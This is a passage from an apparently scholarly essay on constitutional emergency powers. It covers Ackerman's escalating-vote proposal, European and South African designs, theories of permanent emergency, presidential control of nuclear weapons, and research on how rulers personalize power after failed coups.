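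| Vote | Months after the first vote | Votes needed to continue | Votes against that end the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial approval | 0 | 51 | 50 |
| First renewal | 2 | 60 | 41 |
| Second renewal | 4 | 70 | 31 |
| Third renewal | 6 | 80 | 21 |
| Later renewals | 8, 10, 12 and so on | 80 | 21 |

An opposition with 45 seats would lose the initial vote but could end the emergency two months later. With 35 seats it would have to wait four months, and with 25 seats six months, which was also the Roman limit. An opposition with 20 seats could never end the emergency alone, but it would need only one defector from the government side. In the United States, both houses of Congress would have to approve each extension, so a large enough minority in either house could block the extension.

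Ackerman expects the escalator to influence the government well before a vote to extend the powers fails. A president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Nervous legislators could support the first extensions and then oppose a later one without seeming soft on terrorism.

Needing those votes also gives the executive a reason to hide its mistakes, so Ackerman would give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees, along with immediate access to all documents. A government might also let an emergency lapse and declare a new one the next day, when it would again need only 51 votes. To prevent this, he would start the threshold for a new emergency where the old one left off and lower it by one step every two months.

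The drawback is that 21 members could end an emergency that the other 79 believed necessary, or demand something unrelated in return for their votes. Ackerman still prefers this to an absolute time limit. Poland's constitution lets the president declare an emergency for up to 90 days, with a single extension of up to 60. Ackerman argues that such a limit encourages the government to break the law if the danger lasts longer.

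South Africa's 1996 constitution raises the vote needed to extend an emergency in fewer steps than Ackerman proposes. A simple majority can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and then extend it once for up to three months, but every later extension needs 60 percent of the National Assembly's members. The African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without another party's votes. It would have been 14 seats short of the 70 percent threshold in Ackerman's proposal.

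### The French and German designs

Article 16 of the French constitution of 1958 relies far more on the president. It applies when a serious and immediate threat to the nation has interrupted the proper functioning of its public authorities. The president must consult the prime minister, the heads of both chambers of parliament and the Constitutional Council, but can ignore their advice and take whatever measures the circumstances require. Parliament meets throughout, and the president may not dissolve the National Assembly, its lower house.

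Charles de Gaulle is the only president to have used Article 16. In April 1961 a group of generals seized power in Algiers to stop France from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle invoked the article on 23 April, and the revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September. He used them to set up special courts and to lengthen detention without charge. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled in 1962 that it could not review his decision to invoke the article. Ackerman thinks the declaration was justified and notes that de Gaulle drew much criticism for keeping the powers in the months that followed.

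De Gaulle gave up the powers, but he alone decided when the emergency began and ended, which violates two of Rossiter's conditions. Since a 2008 reform, the head of either chamber, 60 deputies or 60 senators can ask the Constitutional Council after 30 days whether the conditions for using the powers still apply. After 60 days, the Council examines the question on its own initiative. It can publish an opinion but cannot order the president to stop using the powers.

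West Germany's emergency amendments of 1968 were largely a response to Weimar, and they passed only after years of protest from students and trade unions. The most far-reaching, the "state of defence", covers an armed attack or the imminent threat of one. It requires a two-thirds vote in the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. If the Bundestag cannot meet, a joint committee of both chambers decides. During a state of defence, the authorities may hold people for up to four days without a court hearing, but the Constitutional Court keeps working and nobody may dissolve the Bundestag. The ban on dissolution prevents a repeat of 1930, when Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag. Only 15 percent of constitutions with emergency provisions had a similar ban by 2017, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*.

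The German rules are weaker on how a state of defence ends. The Bundestag can end it at any time with the Bundesrat's consent, and must do so once the conditions no longer apply, but there is no expiry date. In a 100-seat chamber, 34 members could block the declaration, but once it passed they could not end it without a majority. Ackerman sees this as a flaw, but Johnson (2026), in *Permanent Emergency*, praises Germany for letting the legislature decide when the emergency ends. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so nobody knows how well these rules would work.

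These designs differ most in what happens if nobody acts. A Roman dictator's power expired, as would an emergency under Ackerman's escalator. De Gaulle's powers continued until he gave them up, and a German state of defence would continue until both chambers ended it. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 falls in between, because an emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it with a notice.

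### Loyal majorities

A rule that requires the legislature's consent achieves little if the legislature always agrees. Rossiter himself thought it hardly practicable to expect an independent decision from a legislature in which the executive has a disciplined party majority. Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948. Each declaration can last no more than a year, but the Knesset, its parliament, can renew it by simple majority and has always done so. Johnson reports that one justification for renewal is to preserve directives that are valid only during an emergency. A member who thinks the danger has passed may therefore still vote to renew to keep those directives in force.

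The escalator is a partial answer, since few governments control 80 percent of a parliament, but details of the rule can still decide the outcome. In March 2020 the Hungarian parliament voted 137 to 53 to let the government rule by decree with no end date. The majority was 72 percent of those voting but only 69 percent of the chamber's 199 members, so the result at Ackerman's 70 percent step would have depended on whether the rule counted absent members.

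A larger problem is that opposition parties may vote to extend an emergency. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French National Assembly voted by 551 to 6 to extend a state of emergency declared under a 1955 statute. Thirteen months later, it approved the fifth extension by 288 to 32. That was 90 percent of the votes cast, enough to meet even Ackerman's highest threshold if absent members did not count. Between the two votes, an attacker in Nice had killed 86 people. Ackerman had conceded that repeated attacks could hold a very large majority together, and that no legal structure would protect civil liberties if attacks became too frequent. His scheme is therefore most useful when a threat fades and the government is reluctant to admit it.

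A determined majority can also change the rules. Ghana's 1957 constitution did not let the executive declare an emergency alone, and scored 0.14 on the Index of Emergency Powers. Its 1969 constitution gave the head of government that power, and the score rose to 0.51.

### Governments that avoid declaring an emergency

Strict conditions apply only if a government uses the procedure they govern. Bjørnskov and Voigt's finding that governments substitute decrees for declarations suggests that many will choose an easier procedure, and South Africa is a clear example. In March 2020, its government responded to the pandemic by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead of a constitutional state of emergency. A minister could extend the state of disaster a month at a time without a parliamentary vote, and it lasted just over two years. The constitution's requirement of a larger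 parliamentary majority for later extensions never applied.

Ackerman feared that absolute limits on emergency rule would lead governments to break the law. Poland's government reached such a limit in 2021 but did not have to break the law, because its majority in parliament could change it. The government had declared a state of emergency along the border with Belarus, where large numbers of migrants were trying to cross, and had used its one permitted extension. When that ran out, parliament amended an ordinary law on border protection so that the interior minister could keep people out of the area.

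Strict emergency rules may even encourage governments to use ordinary laws instead. A prime minister who can impose a curfew under a public health statute has little reason to choose a procedure that requires a larger majority every two months. One solution is to attach the limits to the powers themselves, so that a curfew or detention without charge needs regular renewal whatever the government calls the situation. Germany did something similar during the pandemic. From March 2021, the Bundestag's finding of a national epidemic emergency, made under an ordinary infection law, lapsed after three months unless the Bundestag renewed it. The Bundestag did so twice, then let the finding expire that November but kept some restrictions under a revised law.

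### How emergencies end

Johnson argues that emergencies last too long mainly because constitutions regulate how they begin much more than how they end. The figures partly support this, since more constitutions require someone other than the declarer to approve a declaration than combine a time limit with legislative approval of extensions. But the share with such time limits nearly doubled between 1979 and 2017, so drafters have been paying more attention to how emergencies end.

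An expiry date may still be less effective than it looks. The French state of emergency declared in 2015 was originally due to last twelve days but lasted almost two years, until November 2017. Just before it expired, parliament wrote several of its powers into permanent law, so the police and officials kept much of the authority it had given them, including powers to restrict people's movements without a warrant, close places of worship and set up security perimeters.

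Rossiter's conditions do not clearly rule this out. He wrote that emergency measures should never be permanent, but he accepted lasting changes if the legislature expressly approved them, as the French parliament did. He also wanted legislatures to debate such changes in less troubled times, but the French emergency was still in force when parliament voted.

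## The view that long rivalry makes emergency government permanent

Several writers have argued that governments caught up in a rivalry between great powers never return to normal. Such a rivalry can last for decades, whereas the French parliament made some emergency powers permanent after two years of attacks. Rossiter's rule that emergency powers must end with the crisis is hard to apply when nobody can say whether the crisis is over. President Harry Truman declared a national emergency over the Korean War in 1950. According to Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (2020), the United States later used the declaration to justify sending troops to Vietnam and did not repeal it until 1976.

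The best-known versions of this view disagree about what kind of power grows, who gains it and why they keep it.

### Higgs and the ratchet effect

The economist Robert Higgs set out his theory of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government in the twentieth century. He divides each crisis episode into five stages. Government grows at its normal rate before the crisis, expands suddenly when the crisis begins, stays near its peak for a while, shrinks when the crisis passes, and then resumes normal growth from a higher level than it would otherwise have reached.

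A ratchet leaves government power permanently above the level it would have reached on its pre-crisis trend. Suppose an index of government power stands at 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, which would take it to about 122 in ten years. A war pushes it up to 180, and by the tenth year it has fallen to 140. This is a ratchet if the 18-point gap does not close later. A fall to 120 would not be a ratchet, because the index would be below its old trend even though the government would still be more powerful than before the war.

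Higgs cares less about how much a government spends than about which economic decisions it controls. Conscription gives a government a new kind of power, whereas hiring more volunteers for the army only raises its spending. Higgs suspects that democracies prefer commands to payments because commands hide the cost. If the government paid every soldier and every owner of steel or rubber a market price, voters would see from their tax bills what the war was costing them and might turn against it.

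Government does not shrink all the way back partly because officials and the people who benefit from their programmes fight to keep them. Econlib notes, for example, that New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War. Higgs thinks such interests explain only part of the ratchet, because courts also changed how they read the Constitution and Congress put new legal limits on businesses. He adds that a crisis changes what people believe. If a wartime government decides who may buy aluminium but still holds elections on time and leaves newspapers in private hands, earlier warnings about tyranny look exaggerated, and people become more willing to accept the same controls next time.

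This is plausible but hard to test. Higgs compares ideology with technology in studies of economic growth, where economists often infer technological change from the growth that measured causes don't explain. A researcher who infers ideology in the same way could mistake any unmeasured cause for it. Higgs also concedes that opponents of big government might win converts by pointing to the failures of wartime controls.

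### Tilly on war and state-building

Higgs begins with a modern state that already exists. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, argues that war created such states in Europe. Rulers needed men, food and money to defeat their rivals, so they built tax offices, courts and police forces. These also helped them subdue local lords and made the next war easier to pay for. France's royal debt grew from 300 million francs in 1595 to about 3 billion, roughly eighteen years of royal revenue, in 1715.

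Tilly finds that taxes rarely fell back after a war. Britain fits this pattern only in part. Its taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, but Parliament abolished the income tax in 1816 and did not bring it back until 1842.

Tilly's more important point is that when ordinary people fought hard against taxes and conscription, rulers made concessions, including guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. Some executive constraints therefore grew out of the same rivalries that made European states strong. Many newer states got their weapons and military training from a foreign patron, often the United States or the Soviet Union. Their rulers had less need to bargain with their own people, and their armies overshadowed every other institution. Tilly admits that the essay offers "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is best read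 as a sketch of a mechanism. The argument implies that rivalry is most dangerous where rulers can compete without much help from their population.

### Lasswell's garrison state

In *The Garrison State*, the American political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941) imagined a future in which soldiers, or "specialists on violence", displace businessmen as the most powerful group. Air raids had made civilians as vulnerable as soldiers, so a country preparing for war would have to organise its whole population. The officers in charge would need to learn how to run factories, manage staff and shape public opinion.

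In Lasswell's garrison state, everyone has a duty to work, and those who refuse must "obey or die". The rulers replace elections with plebiscites and either abolish the legislature or let it meet briefly each year to approve their decisions. They level incomes somewhat to keep up morale, but hold back consumer goods and use war scares to make people accept the shortage. A scare that never leads to fighting eventually stops working, and Lasswell thought the rulers would then want some bloodshed. He also thought they might avoid war because the top officers would have to give up some of their own income to keep the public on their side.

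Lasswell called the garrison state probable but not inevitable. He also distinguished it from ordinary wartime government, in which people regard military authority as temporary. A garrison state would need that authority to be permanent and accepted.

### Agamben on the exception that becomes normal

Agamben (2005) argues in *State of Exception* that emergency government can become permanent in a democracy without soldiers taking over. He traces how French governments kept the habit of ruling by decree after the First World War. The president declared a state of siege on 2 August 1914 that lasted until October 1919. Parliament did not sit for the first six months and later delegated much of its work, for instance by letting the government regulate the food trade by decree.

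In 1924 the French government obtained special financial powers for four months to defend the franc, and in 1935 Pierre Laval's government issued more than 500 decrees to avoid devaluing it. Léon Blum and the left attacked the practice as fascist. Two years later Blum, by then prime minister, asked for full powers himself. Agamben concludes that all sides had by then accepted a practice that began in wartime. He thinks Western governments have since had less need to declare emergencies because they treat security measures as a normal way to govern.

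The French history is persuasive, but Agamben generalizes too far from cases like it. He claims that constitutional dictatorship leads inevitably to totalitarian rule, but Switzerland, one of his own examples, gave its executive unlimited powers in 1914 and did not become totalitarian. The French parliament also remained able to refuse, denying Blum the powers that it granted his successor. Agamben's claim is also hard to disprove, because he holds that a state of exception needs no formal declaration.

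Higgs and Tilly focus mainly on how much the state controls, Lasswell on soldiers displacing civilians, and Agamben on the executive taking over lawmaking. None of them gives much reason to expect one person to gain power over everyone else in the executive, as the US president did in decisions about using nuclear weapons.

### How the president came to control the bomb

At first no single person controlled the atomic bomb. Under a 1943 agreement, the United States needed Britain's consent to use it against another country. The secretary of war approved the order to bomb Japan, and the general in charge of the bomb project later described Truman's part as a decision not to upset existing plans. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* recounts how this changed on 10 August 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, when Truman ordered that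 nobody drop another atomic bomb on Japan without his express authority. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave custody of U.S. atomic bombs to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The president could direct the Commission to deliver bombs to the military for whatever use he thought national defence required. The Act did not specify who could order an atomic attack, but the armed forces could not carry one out unless the president had first directed the Commission to give them bombs.

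The Act also continued the strict secrecy of the wartime project. As *Security Classification of Information* explains, the Act created a legal category of protected atomic information called "Restricted Data". Even the number of bombs was closely guarded, which made it hard for most members of Congress to judge the policy they were funding.

On 21 July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to hand over the whole stockpile of atomic bombs to the military. He argued that divided control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack and that troops needed to practise with the weapons they would use. The meeting went badly for Forrestal, according to Wellerstein (2025). Truman told the officials that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people, and two days later he announced that he had refused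 the request.

That September a report by the National Security Council stated for the first time that the president would decide whether to use atomic weapons. It advised against settling in advance when to use them, because "a prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster". This familiar argument, that nobody can foresee an emergency, also served to keep the question from the public. The report argued that if the American people were to decide at all, they should do so during an actual emergency. It warned that an earlier debate might raise moral doubts, which the Soviet Union might take for weakness.

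In November 1950 the White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorise use of the atomic bomb, but no such law existed. Defenders of this authority now usually cite the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, an argument that appeared some time later.

Truman never let the military have more than nine complete nuclear weapons. By January 1961 his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, had given it about 90 percent of a stockpile of more than 18,000, partly because new designs came as sealed units and planners wanted to respond very quickly. Eisenhower also authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. The president kept exclusive authority in principle, but more people gained the practical ability to start a nuclear war. Later presidents tightened the rules again.

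The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons thus began as a restraint on generals and became a way to answer an attack within minutes. A president today needs nobody else's consent to order a launch, though CNAS's *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021) rejects the idea that presidents can use the weapons in any way they like. Officers are supposed to refuse an illegal order, but that is a much weaker safeguard than requiring a second person's approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

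### Wills and Scarry on the constitution

The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the atomic bomb transformed the presidency. The wartime project to build it cost about $2 billion, and most of Congress knew nothing about it. Truman learned the details only after he became president. Wills thinks that later secret agencies and operations followed this model, and that Congress cannot supervise what it does not know about. He also thinks that once citizens accept that the president alone may decide whether millions live or die, they find it hard to insist that he ask permission for anything smaller. He treats the years since 1941 as one continuous emergency, running from the Second World War through the Cold War to the war on terror.

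Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar, goes further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), arguing that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the US Constitution. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Congress has not formally done so since 1942. Scarry also reads the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, as a way of spreading military power across the population. A president can launch a nuclear attack with only a small number of officers, whereas a conventional war requires huge numbers of people who can refuse to fight. If Tilly is right that rulers granted rights because they needed soldiers and taxes, nuclear weapons remove one of their reasons to bargain.

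Both writers are most convincing about a first strike. Few people think a president must wait for a vote while enemy missiles are in the air, but a first strike would start a war. Their account of how presidents gained so much power is less convincing. Presidents had sent troops into combat without a declaration of war long before 1945, and Truman did so in Korea with conventional forces. Few lawyers share Scarry's reading of the Second Amendment. The claim that the bomb changed the constitution also understates Congress's responsibility. Presidential directives created the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and Congress has passed none of the bills its members have repeatedly introduced to limit it.

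### Friedberg's counter-case

*In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg, 2000) argues that the Cold War could have made the United States far more like the state Lasswell feared, and that domestic opposition prevented it. Friedberg examines how the government raised money and soldiers and how it directed arms production, military research and the industries that supported them. In each area, opponents defeated an alternative that had influential supporters and would have required a stronger and more intrusive state.

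Resistance to taxes limited military spending from the start. For the 1950 budget, the military chiefs first wanted about $30 billion, and Truman held them to less than half of that. The Korean War pushed defence spending to about 14 percent of national output in 1953. It fell to about 9 percent by 1960 and below 5 percent in the late 1970s, roughly where it had been just before the war. This is mixed evidence for Higgs's theory, because spending stayed high for years after the fighting ended but eventually fell even though the rivalry continued.

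Truman also wanted every young man to undergo military training. Congress debated the idea for years, and the House of Representatives effectively killed it in 1952 by 236 votes to 162. The country relied instead on a draft that took only some of the eligible men and ended in 1973.

Central planning met similar opposition. The government sold off many of its wartime factories and bought most of its weapons from private companies. It used tax breaks to encourage firms to move away from likely targets instead of ordering them to go. Wage and price controls returned during the Korean War but ended in 1953. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that authorized them, is still in force in a narrower form.

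Friedberg attributes this restraint mainly to American institutions and beliefs. The separation of powers gave opponents many opportunities to block a plan, and distrust of central government was so common that merely calling a plan statist could damage it. Some of the strongest opponents of a larger state held high office, including President Eisenhower, who worried that excessive military spending would produce a garrison state.

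Not everyone thinks the outcome was so restrained. The Claremont Review of Books contrasts Friedberg with the historian Michael Hogan, whose *A Cross of Iron* gives a darker account of the national security state, though Hogan too thinks it could have been much worse. Friedberg agrees that the government was much larger in 1950 than in 1930, but says it was still far smaller than many influential people thought it had to be. But almost any outcome looks modest beside the most ambitious plans. Posner and Vermeule's dispute with their critics over Congress depended on a similar choice of baseline.

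The political scientist Stephen Krasner offered another explanation, that nuclear weapons let even a weak government build an overwhelming military force. Friedberg replies that these weapons did not dictate American strategy, since Americans seriously considered strategies that would have demanded much more of society, and the Soviet Union responded to the same weapons very differently. He does not treat the opponents of a strong state as heroes. Many of the southern Democrats among them were racists, and he thinks a complete victory for the most determined opponents might have been catastrophic for America's allies.

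Friedberg sets aside how the federal government was organised internally, so his evidence does not refute Wills. The two arguments may be connected, since Eisenhower relied heavily on nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than a large army. Americans' resistance to taxes and conscription limited the state's power over their lives, but also made the country more dependent on weapons that only the president could order into use.

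### The Soviet Union in the same race

Joseph Stalin's personal power was extreme, but he acquired most of it before the nuclear race. He had defeated his main rivals in the Communist Party by 1929. In 1937 and 1938 his police executed nearly 700,000 people, including many senior party members and army officers. Some historians think fear of a coming war with Germany and Japan contributed to the killing, so an earlier rivalry may have made his rule more violent, but that rivalry cannot explain how he became dominant.

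After Stalin died in March 1953, the remaining leaders began to share power. In June they arrested Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who had overseen the atomic bomb project. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August, and the leaders had Beria shot in December.

Nikita Khrushchev gradually emerged as the strongest of the group, but he never became as secure as Stalin. In June 1957 most members of the party's ruling committee tried to remove him, and he survived only by appealing to the larger Central Committee. His colleagues tried again in October 1964 and forced him to retire. Their complaints included his erratic and domineering style, and they divided his two main posts between Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin. Personalism had fallen sharply while the arms race became more dangerous, with the Soviet arsenal growing, by the usual estimates, from about 100 warheads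 in 1953 to about 5,000 in 1964.

The President and the Bomb contrasts the American president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack with the Soviet system, in which a committee, the Politburo, delegated that power to the military. On that account, the democracy concentrated the power in one person more than the autocracy did. In almost every other respect, the American president was far more constrained, since he faced elections, independent courts and a Congress that could refuse him money.

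Two countries in one arms race are enough to disprove the claim that a long rivalry pushes every government towards the same concentration of power, but they are too few to establish a general rule. Chance also played a part, because the Soviet change began with Stalin's death. The race probably did favour control by a few people, since both governments kept nuclear planning secret and gave their legislatures no say in a launch. But domestic politics had much more influence on how few people had control and what else they controlled.

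## The view that rulers gather personal power in the same way in every regime

Soviet leaders could force Khrushchev out in 1964, but none of them could have removed Stalin. Political scientists explain such differences by asking whether a ruler's allies could remove him, and whether he can weaken them before they try. They developed this theory for dictatorships, but some researchers now take a similar approach to presidents and prime ministers, arguing that leaders of every kind gather personal power through much the same process. On this view, regime type matters less than what a leader is doing to rivals, appointments and oversight.

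### Why allies can restrain a dictator

A dictator needs generals, police chiefs and party officials to carry out his orders. They expect a share of power in return, but nobody can force him to share it. In *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) point out that dictatorships have no independent high court to enforce agreements among the powerful. About two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and almost half involved the military.

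Allies therefore rely on the threat of a coup. In Svolik's (2009) model, from *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the dictator can use his position to take power from his allies, and they can deter him only if he believes they would rebel. They cannot fully observe his actions, and a failed coup could get them killed, so they may let a small encroachment pass. That leaves them weaker when he attempts the next one. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies can still remove the ruler and "established" once they no longer can. Svolik (2012), in *And Then There Was One!*, gives the example of Stalin, who began as one of several leaders and ended up subordinating the main Soviet institutions to himself.

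Ruling councils can make the threat more believable. Gehlbach and colleagues summarise a model by Roger Myerson in which a leader promises to reward two supporters for defending him. If each supporter sees only his own reward, the leader can cheat one and keep the other's help. If both sit on a council and can see what the other receives, they can abandon him together. This gives them more reason to trust his promise, so a dictator may be safer with a council that makes him easier to remove. Boix and Svolik (2009) add that such councils work only while the allies are able to rebel, and that rulers abandon the councils when the balance of power shifts markedly.

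The strongest member of a ruling group is not always safe. In an example from Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, four leaders have 3, 4, 5 and 10 units of power. The strongest could defeat any two of the others, but the three weaker ones have 12 units together. They can trust each other because none of them could then overpower the other two. So they combine to remove the strongest, as the Soviet leaders did with Beria in 1953. If there is also a fifth leader with 20 units, representing Stalin, the model predicts that nobody is removed. Stalin's death could therefore have put Beria in danger without making him weaker.

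### How a crisis can make a power grab safe

An emergency could change the allies' decision about whether to rebel, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that power in a dictatorship is worth 20 points, and the ruler and his allies have 10 each. He is considering a grab that would raise his share to 14 and cut theirs to 6. If they rebel and win, they get back their 10 points and he loses everything. If they rebel and fail, they get nothing.

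| Situation | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Expected value of rebelling | Value of giving in | Allies' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 70% | 7 | 6 | Rebel |
| Emergency | 40% | 4 | 6 | Give in |
| After the emergency, with loyal commanders in place | 50% | 5 | 6 | Give in |

In normal times, the power grab would be a bad gamble for the ruler. He already has 10 points, and the grab would give him a 30 percent chance of keeping 14, worth 4.2 on average. In the emergency, he gains 4 points at no risk, because curfews and surveillance make it harder to plot and anyone who moves against him looks like a traitor.

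The last row shows that a brief emergency can have lasting effects. If the chance of success returns to 70 percent, the allies can take back what they lost. But if the ruler has used the emergency to appoint commanders who owe him their careers, the chance may recover only to 50 percent, and the allies will leave things as they are.

A crisis can also strengthen the allies' threat to rebel. A lost war may discredit the ruler and turn his army against him. If a rebellion then had a 90 percent chance of success, the allies would resist any power grab that left them with less than 9 points. The theory predicts that rulers gain personal power only after crises that weaken the allies' threat.

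### What happened after failed coups

A failed coup should be one of those crises, because it exposes the plotters and frightens everyone else. For *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Koga collected data on military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969 to 2003. Koga argues that any coup, whether it fails or brings a new dictator to power, briefly makes it harder for the elite to organise against the ruler.

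*The Rush to Personalize* (Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, 2023) and its online appendix test how failed coups affect personalism. They use a 0-to-1 personalism index for 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, and compare each dictator's score in the three years before and after a failed coup. On average, a dictator's score rose by 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in a year when he survived one. The main model predicts that a failed coup raises the score from 0.37 to 0.50 within two years.

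Dictators who survive coups may differ from other dictators in ways that also affect their scores. The researchers therefore compared 23 dictators who had survived a coup with a group built from dictators whose scores had followed a similar path beforehand. They chose the comparison group from dictators who had faced successful coups but no failed ones, reasoning that luck often decides which coups succeed. A year after the failed coup, the survivors' scores were 0.06 higher than the comparison group's.

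Siaka Stevens, the prime minister of Sierra Leone, shows how fast this can happen. In March 1971 soldiers attacked his residence, and the army's commander took over the coup before other officers arrested him. Within a month Stevens had brought in troops from neighbouring Guinea to protect him, stepped up the purge he had begun in October 1970 of officers from a rival ethnic group, and proposed a new paramilitary force. He also pushed through a new constitution that made him executive president, and his score rose from 0.25 to 0.59.

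In the wider data, dictators used the opportunity mostly to promote loyal officers and purge others. The researchers found no clear effect on who controlled the ruling party's executive committee. Purges are an obvious response to a coup and one of the eight items in the index, so the researchers repeated the analysis without purges and still found the effect on the security forces.

Two things weaken the finding. Over a dictator's whole time in office, the estimated effect is smaller and often too imprecise to rule out chance, so it is unclear how much of the jump lasts. Dictators also provoke some of the coups. Algeria's Houari Boumédiène stopped convening his ruling council in June 1967, when his rivals had a majority on it, and dismissed or reassigned several of them that December. His army chief attempted a coup only after that. The researchers found that scores rose after failed coups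 and not before them, but a dictator may already be planning a power grab that does not yet show in the yearly scores.

### Assassination attempts and civil wars

Timoneda and colleagues found that failed assassinations did not help rulers gather power as well as failed coups did, which suggests that rulers need more than a pretext. After a failed assassination, scores fell sharply at first and then rose slowly. They argue that an assassin usually acts alone or with a few others, so the attempt reveals little about who else is disloyal. It also threatens the ruler more than his allies, so they have less reason to accept tighter control for their own protection.

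Scores dipped slightly after the start of a civil war and then recovered. Rebels come from outside the regime, so a ruler does not learn from a rebellion which insiders are his enemies. A rebellion may also make him more dependent on his army.

*The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the start of a civil conflict is a temporary shock that changes what elites want and can do, which lets dictators personalize power. Timoneda and colleagues give a similar explanation for the effect of failed coups, but they found no such effect for civil conflict.

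Researchers define conflict differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Many use "civil war" only for fighting that kills at least 1,000 people in a year, while a common threshold for "armed conflict" is 25 deaths. A small insurgency could frighten elites into backing the ruler without making him depend on his generals, whereas a large war could do both. In an average over all civil wars, increases in some countries would then be offset by decreases in others. Timoneda and colleagues also examined civil wars only as a side test. They plotted average scores around the start of each war and did not separate wars that threatened the capital from distant ones.

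The evidence on failed coups is therefore much stronger than the evidence on emergencies in general. Unlike a flood or an epidemic, a coup attempt comes from the people who are supposed to restrain the ruler.

### Why powerful allies may not resist

Svolik's model treats the ruling coalition as a single actor, but real coalitions have many members. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) asks why ruling coalitions that could resist a power grab fail to do so. One possible answer is free riding. Every member would benefit if somebody stopped the dictator, but whoever moves first takes most of the risk, so each waits for another to act.

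A standard model, the volunteer's dilemma, suggests that larger groups are less likely to stop a power grab. Suppose that any single member could stop the grab by speaking out, that stopping it is worth 10 points to every member, and that each member who speaks out loses 5. If all the members reason alike and cannot agree on who should speak, the chance that nobody does is (5/10)^(n/(n−1)), where n is the number of members. That chance is 25 percent with two members and 46 percent with ten, because each of the ten speaks out only about 7 percent of the time.

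In practice, one objector is rarely enough to restrain a ruler, and members of the elite must also trust one another. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that even where power-sharing is widespread, elites who lack cohesion can lose their influence over the dictator. Spreading power among more people may therefore not make a ruler easier to restrain, contrary to common belief. Ten ministers who meet every week may restrain a ruler better than a hundred notables who hardly know each other. An emergency that stops the ministers from meeting, or moves decisions to a small crisis committee, could weaken them even if they kept all their formal powers.

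### Xi and Putin

Xi Jinping has gathered personal power in China since becoming head of the Communist Party in November 2012. Before then, China seemed to have solved the problem of restraining its leaders, and Svolik could still cite it in 2012 as a dictatorship where leadership changes were regular and institutionalized. An anti-corruption campaign under Xi removed many senior officials and officers, including the former security chief Zhou Yongkang, who received a life sentence in 2015. In January 2016 Xi broke up the army's four powerful general departments and put their successors directly under the military commission that he chairs. In March 2018 the legislature voted by 2,958 to 2 to abolish the president's two-term limit, and in October 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general.

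Xi consolidated power without a failed coup or declared emergency. His anti-corruption campaign was popular and let him remove rivals one at a time, which fits the gradual path in Svolik's model better than a sudden jump after a shock. China's succession rules also depended on senior leaders who were willing to enforce them, and the rules offered little protection once those leaders feared being investigated themselves.

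Vladimir Putin became acting president of Russia on the last day of 1999. Timoneda and colleagues contrast him with dictators who survived coups, because his score rose only from 0.54 to 0.61 during the 2000s. He did use crises, however. In September 2004, ten days after a school siege in Beslan ended with more than 330 people dead, he announced that voters would no longer elect regional governors directly. The siege had little to do with how governors were chosen, but the change gave him much more control over appointments. In 2020, constitutional amendments reset his term count so that he could stay in office until 2036.

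Putin faced something close to a coup in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries marched towards Moscow. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the military leadership, not the president. He died in a plane crash two months later, and over the following year Putin replaced the defence minister and investigators arrested several senior defence officials. Similar events followed failed coups elsewhere, but by then Putin had few rivals left who could restrain him.

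### Extending the theory to elected leaders

Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that political authority is becoming concentrated in individual executives across regime types, and that fixed labels such as "personalist autocracy" hide this change. They treat personalization as a process that may stop or reverse before it produces personalist rule. They say it works through distinct mechanisms that weaken institutional checks and collective decision-making.

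Richter, Llanos and colleagues (2025), in *Personnel Management, Institutional Engineering, and Coercion*, define the personalization of power in a way that fits any chief executive. Leaders personalize power by taking observable steps to gain it at the expense of other political actors, either by increasing their own authority or by reducing oversight. They can do this when the government makes policy or carries it out. In 1971 Stevens used all three mechanisms named in the title when he picked a loyal army chief, rewrote the constitution and had the coup's leader executed.

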